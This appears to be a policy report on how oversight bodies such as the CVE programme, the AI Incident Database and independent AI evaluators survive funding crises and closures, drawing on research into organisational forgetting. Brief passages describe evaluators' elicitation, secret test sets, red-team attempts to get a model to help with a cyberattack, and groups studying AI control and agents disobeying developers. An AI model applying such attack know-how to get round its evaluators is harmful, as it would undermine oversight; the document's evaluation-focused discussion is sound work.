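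The maintainers' account may be biased, since several of them had a stake in the commercial product and a free database would have competed with it. Critics had also complained that a database with paid licences was not very open. Still, selling subscriptions is a reasonable response when volunteers have spent a decade asking an industry to help pay for something it uses and it has mostly refused. The closure did less damage than it might have because CVE was still free.

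### The CVE contract in April 2025

MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, has operated the CVE programme since 1999. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) funds the programme. *CVE*, a post by CERT-EU, the security team that protects EU institutions, explains that MITRE relies on a network of numbering authorities to assign identifiers to newly discovered flaws. There were 453 of these authorities in April 2025, many of them software companies that number flaws in their own products.

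On 15 April 2025 Yosry Barsoum, a vice president of MITRE, warned the CVE Board, which advises the programme, that the contract would expire the next day and that service might break down. The letter leaked almost immediately. Beardsley (2025), who was on the board, recalls in *CVE Marches On* hearing of it in about a dozen group chats before seeing the email. Late that night CISA used an option in the contract to extend it (Nextgov/FCW, *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse*, 2025). The contract was worth $57.8 million and the option ran for 11 months, to 16 March 2026, according to federal documents that The Record, a security news site, examined.

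CISA later denied that money had been the problem. *Statement from Matt Hartman on the CVE Program* called it "a contract administration issue" that the agency had resolved before the contract lapsed. But Barsoum told reporters that CISA had "identified incremental funding" to keep the programme going, which sounds like a funding problem. The two statements are compatible if CISA always meant to pay but was slow to find and approve the funds. The distinction made little difference to users, because either a late signature or a budget cut would have stopped the service.

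Without funding, CVE would have stopped adding new entries, though existing records would have stayed available on GitHub, a site for sharing code and data, as CPO Magazine noted. eSecurity Planet quoted Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, comparing the loss of CVE to "tearing out the card catalog from every library at once", which is somewhat exaggerated. But the lack of new entries would quickly have become serious, because attackers are especially interested in new flaws that defenders haven't fixed.

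The extension was fairly easy to arrange because the contract already included the option. CISA did not have to find a new operator, and MITRE's staff had not left. If the contract had lapsed for three months, restarting would have been much harder.

### The backup schemes

On 16 April members of the CVE Board announced the CVE Foundation, a nonprofit meant to end the programme's dependence on one government. It's unclear how much the foundation could have done in an emergency, because it had been public for only a day and MITRE still had the staff and systems that published the records.

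VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, reserved blocks of CVE numbers so that it could keep assigning them through a short interruption to the system. Luxembourg's computer emergency centre, CIRCL, started GCVE, a scheme in which separate organisations issue numbers without a central authority. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, launched its own vulnerability database in May 2025, a project that EU law already required.

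The European database is a weaker backup than it appears because it is largely built from CVE numbers, according to *CVE at a Crossroads* by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. The institute wants a global catalogue with a more inclusive board, and wants other governments to share the cost, which the United States has always paid alone. Having several funders would make the catalogue less likely to stop suddenly, but they would have to agree on budgets and rules, and some of them don't trust each other with information about unfixed flaws.

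A backup can also weaken the system it is supposed to protect. If European and American companies used different sets of numbers, someone would have to keep a table matching the two, and errors in the table could leave a known flaw unfixed. The best backup for a numbering system is probably one that keeps the same numbers and can take over the publishing. VulnCheck's modest precaution came closer to this than the more ambitious schemes.

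### CVE's funding and governance in late 2026

CVE's funding now looks fairly safe. Six weeks after the scare, the CVE Board (2025) was still compiling questions about funding to send to its sponsor. In January 2026, according to its minutes, the CVE Board (2026) heard that there would be no "funding cliff" in March and that plans extended well beyond then. CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract. Sources told the trade magazine CSO Online that CVE had moved from discretionary spending to a protected line in CISA's budget (*CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis*, 2026).

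The main named source for this change is Pete Allor, a board member who also co-founded the CVE Foundation. Allor had argued for a different arrangement, so he had little reason to exaggerate how secure the existing one was. But he was describing his understanding of a contract that MITRE has repeatedly refused to show to a member of its own advisory board. A freedom of information request for it has gone unanswered. An anonymous source called the agreement "a mystery contract with a mystery number". Nobody outside CISA and MITRE can easily check when it expires or what would happen if either wanted to leave.

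Some members of Congress want a firmer legal basis for the CVE programme. *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a proposed addition to the 2027 defence bill. *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that CISA officials warned in August against rules that would make the programme harder to adapt. The board had expressed similar discomfort in January about draft language that, as far as its members knew, Congress had written without consulting the programme. A short law could require CISA to fund CVE and give a year's notice before stopping, without regulating how MITRE writes a record.

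There is also a dispute over who should run it. CISA argues that private operators would have conflicts of interest and might put shareholders ahead of national security. That objection is fair for a company but weak for a nonprofit foundation, which has no shareholders. CISA has also had budget cuts and lost staff. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in October, in *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years*, that Lindsey Cerkovnik, the agency's head of vulnerability response, was leaving.

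The workload is growing fast, largely because AI has made it much easier to find flaws. MITRE and its partners had published more than 67,000 new CVE records in 2026 by mid-September, and *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) gives a forecast of 96,000 for the year. In September, CISA published a plan to improve record quality. *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) quotes experts who support the plan's aims but doubt some of the details. Tom Alrich, who works on software identifiers, said the plan ignored the biggest problem, which is that a growing share of new records don't identify the affected software in a form computers can read. A security team with thousands of programs can't check such records automatically. CVE could therefore keep its funding and publish more records than ever while becoming less useful.

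### How the AI Incident Database began and who pays for it

McGregor started collecting AI failures in a spreadsheet in late 2018. Aviation had become very safe partly by studying every crash, and AI companies had no shared record of their mistakes. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, universities and campaign groups, helped turn the spreadsheet into a public website, which opened in November 2020. The newsletter Dynamically Typed noted at the time that it already held over 1,000 reports and that its code was open. (A report is usually a news article, and one incident can have many.)

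The database then moved to its own organisation, the Responsible AI Collaborative, which was recruiting its founding staff by March 2022. The move seems to have gone smoothly. The numbering continued, and the website published regular summaries of new incidents throughout that autumn. Not all the Partnership on AI staff who had worked on the early database followed, but McGregor, its founder, stayed involved, which probably helped more than any documentation could have.

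In February 2024 the Collaborative divided the work with the Digital Safety Research Institute, part of the safety-testing nonprofit UL Research Institutes. The institute develops the code and the Collaborative looks after the data, according to the institute's *DSRI Partners With Responsible AI Collaborative to Research AI Incidents*. The database's staff page lists four engineers from the institute. Their salaries would be a large expense for a small charity, so the database may depend more on the institute than on any cash donor.

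The Collaborative's publicly known grants are small. Open Philanthropy recommended $100,000 for maintaining the database, which might pay one experienced editor for a year. It has other sponsors and takes donations from individuals.

In January 2026 the Collaborative appealed for money. *Funding the AIID* (McGregor, 2026) reported that the site had reached more than 400,000 active users in 2025 and that its hosting costs had jumped in December. In November alone, users had transferred enough data to download the complete database nearly 80,000 times, about once every half minute. McGregor suspected that some of the visitors were AI agents. A free service costs more to run as its use grows, and automated visitors are unlikely to donate.

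McGregor wrote that philanthropic money was poorly suited to maintenance, and invited readers to prove him wrong. Grantmakers often prefer new projects, and maintaining a database produces nothing new to announce. He hoped instead for steady support from firms that help companies manage risk and comply with regulations. The Collaborative began a one-year trial with a limited number of such sponsors, led by Trustible, which sells software for managing companies' use of AI. Sponsors get early and guaranteed access to data, some shared branding, and "direct input into the development of the database".

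These firms have a clear interest in the database. McGregor noted that companies had bought enough advertisements to fill the first page of Google results for its web address, so they were paying Google to reach the database's users when they could have paid the database. Companies also used OSVDB's work without paying, and the AI Incident Database has even less power to make them pay because anyone can download everything in it. It asks for sponsorship instead of selling licences, so a company that declines loses very little.

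Sponsorship also carries a risk that OSVDB's licences mostly didn't, because a compliance firm's customers may include companies whose products appear in the database. "Input into development" could be as harmless as asking for a better search tool, but a sponsor could also do harm by asking for a narrower definition of an incident. There's no sign that any sponsor has done so. A published rule that sponsors have no say over which incidents are included would address most of this concern. The trial should end in early 2027, and its results will help show whether an industry will pay to maintain a free tracker.

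### If the editors stopped

The AI Incident Database lists two people who review submissions and maintain the entries, McGregor and Daniel Atherton. McGregor also runs the Collaborative and works for AVERI, the think tank that promotes AI audits. Atherton is the lead editor and teaches at Georgetown University. The site's rankings credit Atherton with 902 new incidents, compared with 93 for the next named contributor. They also credit Atherton with 3,336 reports, which would be more than half of the 6,173 the database held in May 2026, although the site may not have updated both counts at the same time.

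The team used to be larger. Four people signed a post about editing in May 2023, and two of them are now listed only as former data editors. The team also seems short of time, judging by the AI Incident Database blog. Its summaries of new incidents came out roughly monthly until July 2024, then covered two months each, and since August 2025 have covered three. This may just be a sensible way to save effort, since fewer summaries don't have to mean fewer entries. But a tracker in difficulty would probably also keep its site online and post updates less often.

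If both editors stopped work tomorrow, the existing record would be safe, because many people must already have downloaded copies. The code's MIT licence lets anyone run or change it. Depositing a copy with a third party (data escrow) would add little protection, though it could have saved OSVDB's public entries. The Digital Safety Research Institute's engineers could presumably keep the website running.

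The difficulty would be with new incidents. Anyone could still submit a report, but nobody would decide whether it described a new incident, another account of an old one, or something that didn't belong. McGregor describes the 6,173 reports as 6,173 debates. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) explains that uncertainty about causes, the extent of harm and the technology involved is unavoidable. For instance, when a teenager dies after months of talking to a chatbot, an editor has to decide what to record before any court has ruled, and often without seeing the conversations.

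The editors' guidelines record some of this judgement, and a successor could also learn from old decisions. So could an AI system, and McGregor calls the same reports "6,173 training examples" in his slides. Current language models could probably do most of the routine sorting well, especially matching new articles to known incidents. Someone would still have to decide how to handle kinds of harm that the guidelines don't cover, and answer companies that dispute entries. A part-time editor with good software might be enough, which would make the database cheaper to rescue than an evaluator that needs several full-time specialists.

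### Could the OECD's monitor replace it?

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that advises governments on policy, already runs an automated tracker called the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). Its software collects news from around the world, groups articles about the same event, and uses AI to summarise the event and classify it as an incident, which caused actual harm, or a hazard, which could plausibly lead to harm. The OECD's *AIM* page listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards in early December 2026. The AI Incident Database had a little over 1,200 incidents a year earlier.

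The monitor is fast and covers many countries. Its latest entries came from Greece, Denmark, Egypt and South Korea, among others, and most were no more than two days old. It also explains why the software made each classification. It is probably the better tool for finding out what newspapers reported about AI this week.

The entries cover very different kinds of event. Of the 17 most recent ones with a complete explanation on 3 December, the software had labelled nine as hazards, and seven of those were essentially someone giving a warning. One recorded Elon Musk saying that AI might cause human extinction, and another recorded a former OpenAI researcher predicting a collapse in asset prices. A politician's speech about deepfakes is a different kind of event from a near miss in a hospital. If public figures talked about AI twice as often, the number of recorded hazards would rise even if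 the technology hadn't changed.

The monitor's dates can also be misleading. One entry for 2 December 2026 concerned Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors whose books it had used without permission. The settlement dates from 2025, and the new entry apparently arose from news about a Croatian novelist whose work was among them. A human editor would have added the article to the existing incident. A researcher using the dates to measure trends would have to find and correct such entries.

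The OECD calls its AI incident monitor a beta version that tracks "media discourse", and warns readers not to treat its contents as the organisation's official view. It also reports that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, which could mean that AI has become safer or only that journalists are writing more about other aspects of it.

The monitor would therefore replace some of what users get from the AI Incident Database, mainly news of recent incidents and a large searchable archive, but not a smaller set of incidents that people have checked against one definition. The two could work well together if editors used the monitor to find candidates and then decided which to admit. The OECD, which has a steadier income than any small charity, could also hire a few editors itself. But both trackers rely mostly on news reports, so neither is likely to find a harm that no journalist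 has reported.

### Whether government reporting makes trackers less necessary

Companies know about many incidents that never reach the news, and they have the complaints, logs and engineers to find the cause. But a company that writes down how its product hurt someone may have to give the document to that person's lawyers. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) thinks this is the main reason companies haven't shared incidents, and points to a March 2026 jury verdict that found Meta and Google liable for harm from addictive social media. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown, proposed a network of standardised reporting systems in 2024, but McGregor wrote in 2026 that the network he had hoped for since 2018 had not appeared.

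Governments can require incident reports that a charity can only request. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 require them only for the most serious incidents, and the reports go to officials. California will publish anonymised summaries once a year, starting in 2027. These will show roughly how many critical incidents occurred but usually not which model was involved, so other developers could learn little from them. In June 2026 McGregor judged that the infrastructure for collecting and sharing such data at scale did not yet exist. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress that month, would define the kinds of incident and start with voluntary reporting.

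McGregor recommends that governments begin with security incidents, in which someone attacks or breaks into an AI system. This is probably the most practical way to start, because companies are used to sharing information about security and CVE is a working precedent. But it would leave out much of what the AI Incident Database records, such as a deepfake scam in which the AI system worked as its user intended.

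Careful companies also have reasons to want official figures. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* cites McGregor's argument that without good government statistics, people will blame the most responsible company for harm done by the least responsible one. McGregor has an interest in the subject because he founded a tracker, but the statistics he is arguing for could make that tracker less important.

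For now, the reporting laws hardly reduce the need for an independent tracker, because they cover few incidents and make few details public. If developers had to report every serious failure and a government published the details, the official record would be much better than anything an editor could assemble from newspapers. Independent editors could then concentrate on fraud, harassment and other misuse, which companies often have no duty to report. They might also notice if the official record became less complete. The CVE contract nearly lapsed under a government that considered the programme essential, and a government embarrassed by AI incident figures could deliberately let a similar contract expire.

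## What the closures destroyed and what survived

Some parts of oversight capacity survived the closures far more often than others. The table includes seven organisations and programmes that ended and, for comparison, GovAI, which left Oxford with its team intact. None of them depended on access to unreleased AI models, so the second column covers the working contacts they relied on instead, such as newsrooms, social media platforms and congressional offices. A dash means the organisation worked mainly from public material or its own ideas. Output counts as kept if anyone carried on the same work.

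| | Skilled people | Access and contacts | Records and tools | Public standing | Regular output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Draft | Partly kept | Partly kept | Kept | Partly kept | Lost |
| Meta's US fact-checking programme | Partly kept | Lost | Kept | Kept | Partly kept |
| Stanford Internet Observatory | Partly kept | Lost | Kept | Partly kept | Partly kept |
| Future of Humanity Institute | Partly kept | – | Kept | Lost | Partly kept |
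| Center for AI Policy | Lost | Lost | Kept | Partly kept | Lost |
| OSVDB | Kept | – | Partly kept | Partly kept | Partly kept |
| AI Lab Watch | Lost | – | Kept | Partly kept | Lost |
| GovAI (moved) | Kept | – | Kept | Kept | Kept |

Each mark is a rough judgement. For instance, someone who gave more weight to the advice the Center for AI Policy still offers could reasonably change its last entry to "partly kept".

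Records survived after almost every closure, unsurprisingly, since keeping files online costs little and takes no special skill. Regular work ended or shrank in all seven closures. The worst losses were of contacts, which disappeared in three of the four cases where they mattered.

But some activities lasted as well as the documents did, including Stanford's journal and conference, which had their own income and no urgent deadlines. Testing an AI model is more like the election monitoring that Stanford dropped, because the results are most useful before the company releases the model.

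OSVDB, the database of software flaws, is the main exception. Its team continued its work inside a company, but the public lost free access to the records. A buyer will pay to keep what it can sell, but a charity might have saved the free access.

Most of the people in these cases went on working in or near their old field, but usually not together. GovAI and OSVDB kept their teams because colleagues moved as a group to an organisation that could pay them. GovAI moved while funders were keen to support it, so its success doesn't prove that a weaker organisation could save itself by moving early.

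The table probably overstates how well records survived. Archives show what an organisation published, but outsiders can't tell when notes or raw data have been lost. The table also includes little about access, the loss an AI evaluator has most reason to worry about.

### How fast experience fades

Economists have studied a similar problem in factories and service companies. They start from the learning curve, which the engineer T. P. Wright described in 1936 after noticing that each aeroplane took less work to build than the one before. His estimates led engineers to expect a 20% saving every time the total number of planes built doubled. This simple theory assumes that a company never loses experience, so building the first plane helps as much as building the latest, even if everyone who built the first one has left.

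A later version of the theory allows for forgetting:

K(t) = λK(t−1) + q(t)

Here K is the organisation's accumulated know-how, λ (lambda) is the share it keeps from one month to the next, and q is the new experience it gains during the month. If λ is 1, the organisation forgets nothing. If λ is 0.96 and an organisation with a know-how of 100 stops work completely, it has 96 left after one month, about 92 after two, and about 61 (100 × 0.96¹²) after a year. Its know-how falls below half in the seventeenth month.

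Organisations that stay open also lose experience. With the same λ, an organisation that gains 4 units of experience a month eventually settles at 100 units, because at that level it also loses 4 units a month.

The figure of 0.96 comes from Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* (2000), which analysed how many hours of labour Lockheed needed to build each L-1011 TriStar airliner. Lockheed built 250 of them between 1970 and 1984, and its output varied between 4 and 42 planes a year. Earlier studies had mostly used military planes, whose steady production rate makes any forgetting hard to see.

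At first the L-1011 followed the usual learning curve, and the 112th plane took about a sixth as much labour as the first. Then the labour needed per plane rose again, even though Lockheed kept building more planes. A model without forgetting can't easily explain this. When Benkard allowed experience to fade, the model fitted both the fall and the rise, with a λ of about 0.96.

Workers held much of the experience, and Lockheed's union contract made it harder to keep. Senior workers had a right to better jobs when they opened up and could displace junior colleagues during layoffs, so a single vacancy could put as many as ten people in unfamiliar jobs. Lockheed could therefore lose experience even when few people left.

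Benkard's estimates imply that losing 39% of its experience would raise the labour an aircraft manufacturer needs for each plane by a little over a third. That is expensive, but the manufacturer would still need far less labour than a newcomer. The percentage of experience an organisation loses is not a measure of how much worse it performs.

Forgetting can be much faster. *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations* (Darr, Argote and Epple, 1995) analysed a year and a half of weekly data from 36 pizza stores in southwestern Pennsylvania, all in the same chain but with ten different owners. Costs fell as stores gained experience, but that experience faded rapidly. According to Benkard, Lockheed kept much more of its experience than the pizza stores did.

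The pizza study also found that experience in one store helped other stores with the same owner, but not stores with different owners. An evaluator's know-how may likewise fail to spread through the field by itself. The barrier is probably lower, though, because evaluators publish many of their methods, while pizza franchisees have little reason to help competitors.

### Whether people forget or leave

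An organisation can lose experience because its staff get out of practice or because they leave. The difference matters for closures, in which everyone leaves at once. But most studies had data only on whole companies, and López and Suñé note in *Turnover-induced Forgetting* that researchers had struggled to confirm that departures caused the loss, including in the pizza stores.

In *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, David and Brachet (2011) used records that identified the paramedic on each of about 613,000 ambulance runs for injuries in Mississippi between 1991 and 2005. They measured the time from the alert to the patient's arrival at hospital. Dispatchers send whichever ambulance is close and free, so the best paramedics were unlikely to be getting the easiest cases.

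Ambulance companies kept about 70% of their experience from one quarter to the next, or about 24% over a year, much less than Lockheed kept. David and Brachet found that staff turnover caused about twice as much of this loss as the fading of individual skills. In their model with the most controls, each quarter companies kept about 77% of the experience of paramedics who stayed and 37% of the experience of those who had left.

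If evaluators resemble ambulance companies, a closure would destroy know-how more suddenly than the gradual decline in the simple formula implies, with much of the loss coming in the week the team broke up. A successor that quickly hired the whole team might avoid most of that loss, but one that received only the files would start with far less than 61% of the know-how, however soon it started.

Rebuilding with inexperienced staff is also difficult. López and Suñé studied a production line where workers cut salted cod with a fast mechanical saw. About three permanent employees ran it for part of the year, and the company added temporary workers to meet seasonal demand. The newcomers were cautious around the blade, average experience dropped, and the line became less productive even as its total output grew. A successor that hired three of a closed evaluator's staff and six beginners would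 have a similar problem, and the three would also have to teach the six while running tests.

### Doubts about forgetting

Other economists think the estimates of forgetting are too high. Thompson (2007) used original records from the National Archives to re-examine one of the best-known cases, the building of American Liberty cargo ships during the Second World War. Thompson's estimates of forgetting were much smaller than the earlier ones and "may well be zero".

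The L-1011 result is also in dispute. *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement, 2011) describes work by economists Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski, two of whom had analysed costs at McDonnell Douglas, Lockheed's rival. They pointed out that planes cost more to build during strikes and parts shortages, and that airlines sometimes ask a manufacturer to take parts out of unfinished planes to repair grounded ones. Once they allowed for such disruptions, they found that forgetting mattered much less.

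This objection is serious, but it doesn't settle the matter. Kleiner's team had no figures on Lockheed's parts shortages and used a substitute, and Benkard had already tested whether a strike explained the rise in hours and found that it didn't. The team's evidence from strikes also has limited relevance to closures. Costs returned to normal soon after the strikes ended, and managers took over production-line work while the workers were away, but an evaluator that closes loses its managers too.

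The most encouraging evidence comes from expert work. *Learning and Knowledge Depreciation in Professional Services* examined seven years of projects at an architectural engineering firm and found virtually no loss of knowledge. Engineers write reports and check each other's calculations, so their work is closer to an evaluator's than building aircraft or making pizza is. The firm's ordinary work also leaves a detailed written record, which may help preserve knowledge.

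Levitt, List and Syverson (2013), in *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, found that a car plant learned largely through its workers but stored most of that knowledge outside them. This is consistent with the plant's systems for measuring and improving productivity. An evaluator that recorded its problems and solutions as carefully as the plant did might lose less knowledge when someone left.

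However, the engineering firm and the car plant were open throughout. Their records stayed with people who used them every day and could ask a colleague what an unclear entry meant. The other studies also measured organisations that were still working, so any prediction about closures based on these estimates is a guess. It seems fairly safe to conclude that good records protect a continuing organisation, but it is much less clear how far they would help strangers who received them a year later.

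### Skills that nobody has written down

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) studied how nuclear weapons had developed and spread, and what designers remembered of their work. They concluded that designing the weapons depends heavily on tacit knowledge. If design stopped and nobody trained a new generation, they argued, humanity would in an important but qualified sense have uninvented nuclear weapons, because anyone who wanted them again would have to redo some of the inventing.

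Their article in The Independent gives an example from the Manhattan Project. The physicist Eugene Wigner told a colleague, Edward Teller, that designing the bomb was too simple to be worth moving to Los Alamos for. The laboratory eventually employed several thousand people, and many of them worked on engineering problems that the physicists had expected to be much easier.

The history is good evidence that published physics wasn't enough to build a bomb. The designers' recollections are slightly weaker evidence, since people in most skilled jobs believe outsiders would struggle to do them.

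Evaluators' skills should be easier to recover than weapons designers'. A new team can practise on publicly available AI models every day, at modest cost and without breaking a treaty. It can also compare its results with those other evaluators have published. If the world lost all its evaluators, it would probably have competent ones again within a few years, but companies would have released many models by then.

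### Finding out what a model can really do

Evaluators want to know the most a model can do, but its first attempt at a task is often a poor guide. They therefore write clearer instructions, give the model suitable tools, let it try again, and read the records of its attempts. Evaluators call this elicitation.

A model that scores zero on a test of whether it can break into a computer may lack the ability, but it may also have refused, or needed a program that nobody had installed on the test machine. Someone who has read thousands of records of such tests can often tell which of these happened within minutes, while a beginner may report that the model is harmless.

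A closing evaluator can pass on its instructions, software and examples of past mistakes. These would help a successor with familiar failures, but less with new kinds of failure in new models.

Nobody seems to have measured how much worse a new team would be, though it wouldn't be difficult. An evaluator could give an old test and its written instructions to people who had never run it, then compare their scores for a model with those its own staff got for the same model. A small difference would suggest that the written record contained most of what mattered, while a large one would be a reason to worry about losing staff.

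### Secret tests and failed attempts

Evaluators keep some of their test questions secret because published questions could end up in companies' training data, and a model might then score well by having seen the answers. None of the organisations in the table seems to have depended on secret tests, so there is no precedent for what the board of a closing evaluator would do with them.

When an evaluation organisation closes, its board must decide what to do with its unpublished test questions, and every option has drawbacks. Publishing the questions lets everyone inspect them but ruins them as a test of future models, and some, such as detailed questions about experiments with viruses, are too dangerous to publish. Giving them to an AI company may also ruin them as a test, and would in any case let the company prepare. Another evaluator is the obvious recipient, but it needs secure storage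 and staff who have time to use them. If the board does nothing, the questions may sit on a former employee's laptop until someone leaks or deletes them.

To continue a closed organisation's tests, a successor needs the questions, the answers, the scoring rules, the software in which the tests ran, and the scores of earlier models. Even small changes, such as allowing a model more time, can make new scores impossible to compare with old ones. The successor could check whether the scores are comparable by retesting an older model, but AI companies withdraw old models, so there may be none left to test. It would then have to start a new series, and nobody could tell how much of a rise in scores came from better models and how much from the change of evaluator.

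Failed attempts are even easier to lose. Suppose an evaluator tries twenty ways of getting a model to help with a cyberattack, and only the last one works. Its report will probably describe only that one. Knowing about the other nineteen could save a successor weeks of work, and some might work on the next model. But they are dull to read, and publishing them could help attackers, so they tend to stay in private notes and people's heads.

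When every attempt to make a model do something dangerous fails, that can also be important evidence, but readers need to know how hard the evaluator tried. An evaluator may report "we found no evidence of this ability" after an hour's work by one person or three months' work by a team. Once the evaluator has closed and its notes are gone, nobody can tell which it was.

### Findings that former staff may not discuss

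A former employee may remember what a successor needs but have no right to share it. Confidentiality agreements commonly remain in force after a job or contract ends, and many also require the recipient to return or destroy the other side's documents. An evaluator bound by such terms could have to delete its evidence when it closes. Evaluators' contracts are mostly confidential, so outsiders can't check how common these terms are.

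The AI company would still have its own copy of the evidence, as Anthropic would of what it redacted from METR's report. A successor might read that risks were low but be unable to find out why, so it couldn't easily judge whether the reasons still applied to a newer model.

Hiring the same people would solve only part of the problem. They would still know which questions to ask and where they had found trouble before, and this would probably influence their work even if they disclosed nothing confidential. But they couldn't include the old findings in a new report or explain them to colleagues without the company's permission. A company would presumably more readily approve findings that made it look good, so the surviving record could be more favourable to the company than the full evidence was.

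There are often good reasons for the secrecy. An evaluator with deep access may see security weaknesses, customers' data, or methods that would help someone misuse a model. Releasing everything when an evaluator closes would be reckless, and a company that expected this would be much less likely to give evaluators access.

### When old knowledge is worth saving

A closure arguably destroys less than it appears to. Staff take their skills to new jobs, as the Future of Humanity Institute's researchers did. Evaluators publish many of their methods and release some of their software. AI models also change so fast that much of what an evaluator knew two years ago may no longer be useful.

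The research on forgetting partly supports this. David and Brachet point out that a company loses less when an experienced worker leaves if new technology is already making old skills obsolete. Benkard estimated that about 70% of Lockheed's experience building the L-1011 carried over to a version with a shorter fuselage, even though Lockheed built both in the same plants, and that the first plane of the new type took about 25% more labour as a result. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI. But if 70% of an evaluator's know-how carried over from each generation of models to the next, only about a third of it would still be useful after three generations.

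The forgetting formula can show how much this matters. Suppose an evaluator with a know-how of 100 closes, and nobody does its work for a year. Then either the old team reunites or a completely new team starts, and that team works at the old pace for another year. The table compares the results at two rates of forgetting, the slow rate found at Lockheed and the fast rate found in the Mississippi ambulance companies.

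| | Slow fading (96% kept each month) | Fast fading (70% kept each quarter) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the closure | 100 | 100 |
| After a year without work | 61 | 24 |
| Old team, a year after restarting | 76 | 82 |
| New team, a year after starting | 39 | 76 |

If know-how fades slowly, the old team is still far ahead of the newcomers a year after the restart, so keeping it together is worth a lot of money and effort. If know-how fades fast, the old team has only a small lead, and funders might do just as well to support whoever can start first. These figures assume newcomers learn as quickly as veterans, and they leave out access and reputation, which a new team would probably take longer to earn.

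Fast-changing models weaken the case for preserving an old evaluator, but they don't make it safer to go without one. If know-how fades quickly, three-quarters of it disappears during the year when nobody is working, and companies may release several generations of models in that time. A new team could learn to test the current models fairly soon, but its results would come too late to affect the releases it had missed.

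Evaluators probably have some know-how that goes out of date quickly and some that lasts. Instructions that worked well on one model may be useless for the next, but statistical judgement, the habit of distrusting a surprising score, and an understanding of how AI companies react to bad news should last for years. Written methods capture a lot of the short-lived knowledge, while the lasting kind depends more on people. The knowledge that is easiest to archive may therefore be the first to go out of date.

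Where those people go therefore matters a great deal. Someone who leaves a closed evaluator for a better-paid job at an AI company may do excellent safety work there, perhaps with better access than before. But they can no longer judge the company's models independently, and they may not be able to publish their views on them at all.

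## How exposed today's AI evaluators are

No leading AI evaluator appears to have closed yet, and some are growing quickly. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. The damage from a closure would depend on whether other evaluators could do the same work and whether the problem that caused it would affect them too.

### Who tests the models

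When a developer releases an advanced model, it usually publishes a system card, a document describing the model's tests and risks. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, covers 75 public cards. For every evaluation the cards cited, the study identifies the evaluator and who funded it.

One paper mapped 519 evaluations and found that developers had done 68% of them internally. Outsiders did the other 166 or so, roughly two per card. The same outside evaluators appeared repeatedly in different developers' cards, and some received money from developers they helped to evaluate.

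A small set of foundations, companies and governments also supplied much of the outside evaluators' funding. Some overlap is bound to occur by chance in a field with few funders, but the researchers found that funding was significantly more concentrated than chance alone would produce. The concentration probably has an innocent cause, since few funders have staff who understand evaluations, and they tend to support groups they already trust.

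The study could include only what evaluators and funders disclose, which may bias the result in either direction. Funding looks more concentrated than it is if many small donors are missing, and less concentrated if one donor supports two evaluators through different intermediaries. Developers also write the system cards, so outside tests they preferred not to mention wouldn't appear. A simple count also gives an afternoon's test the same weight as three months of work by a team.

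Developers should test their own models and have the best access to them, so the 68% figure isn't alarming by itself. Without outside evaluators, about two thirds of the evaluations in system cards could continue as before, but readers would have to trust the developers' reports for all of them.

An evaluator that closed would also be harder to replace than the number of evaluators suggests. Brundage and colleagues gave four examples of specialised private evaluators (METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular) and noted that such groups often concentrate on particular risks. If SecureBio closed, a team that studies whether AI agents disobey their developers couldn't simply take over its virology tests.

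### Who pays four of the evaluators

METR discloses more about its funding than most evaluators. Its listed supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK's AI Security Institute. Its first large institutional funding came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. It also earns a small part of its income by providing technical help to the European AI Office. METR's list doesn't show how much each supporter gives, so a reader can't tell how much losing one of them would hurt it.

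METR has tightened its rules on donations. Barnes once wrote that METR was open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies, provided they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. It now refuses gifts from employees of the leading companies. METR's *Why donate?* explains that donations through its recommended website are unrestricted.

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, seems to depend much more on one funder. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. The grant is large for a small research group and may last for years, but Redwood's future could depend largely on whether the foundation renews it.

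Transluce is an independent 501(c)(3) nonprofit. It and its staff are taking no payment from OpenAI for their pilot there, although OpenAI is covering computing costs and providing devices and desks. Transluce's announcement doesn't name the donors who pay the staff.

Apollo Research's income is harder to establish. It received a grant from the AI Safety Fund, whose money came largely from AI companies. It also promotes a product called Watcher, so it may have customers as well as donors. Income from customers would reduce Apollo's reliance on grants, but its independence would then depend partly on who the customers were.

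AI companies have also started to hire evaluators directly. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, and that Anthropic acknowledged in its announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is too large for any single donor or client to close it, but it could drop this work if the fees stopped.

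### Donors who own shares in AI companies

Some of the field's biggest donors have wealth tied to the companies under evaluation. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) says that Jaan Tallinn and the main donors behind Coefficient Giving have invested in Anthropic.

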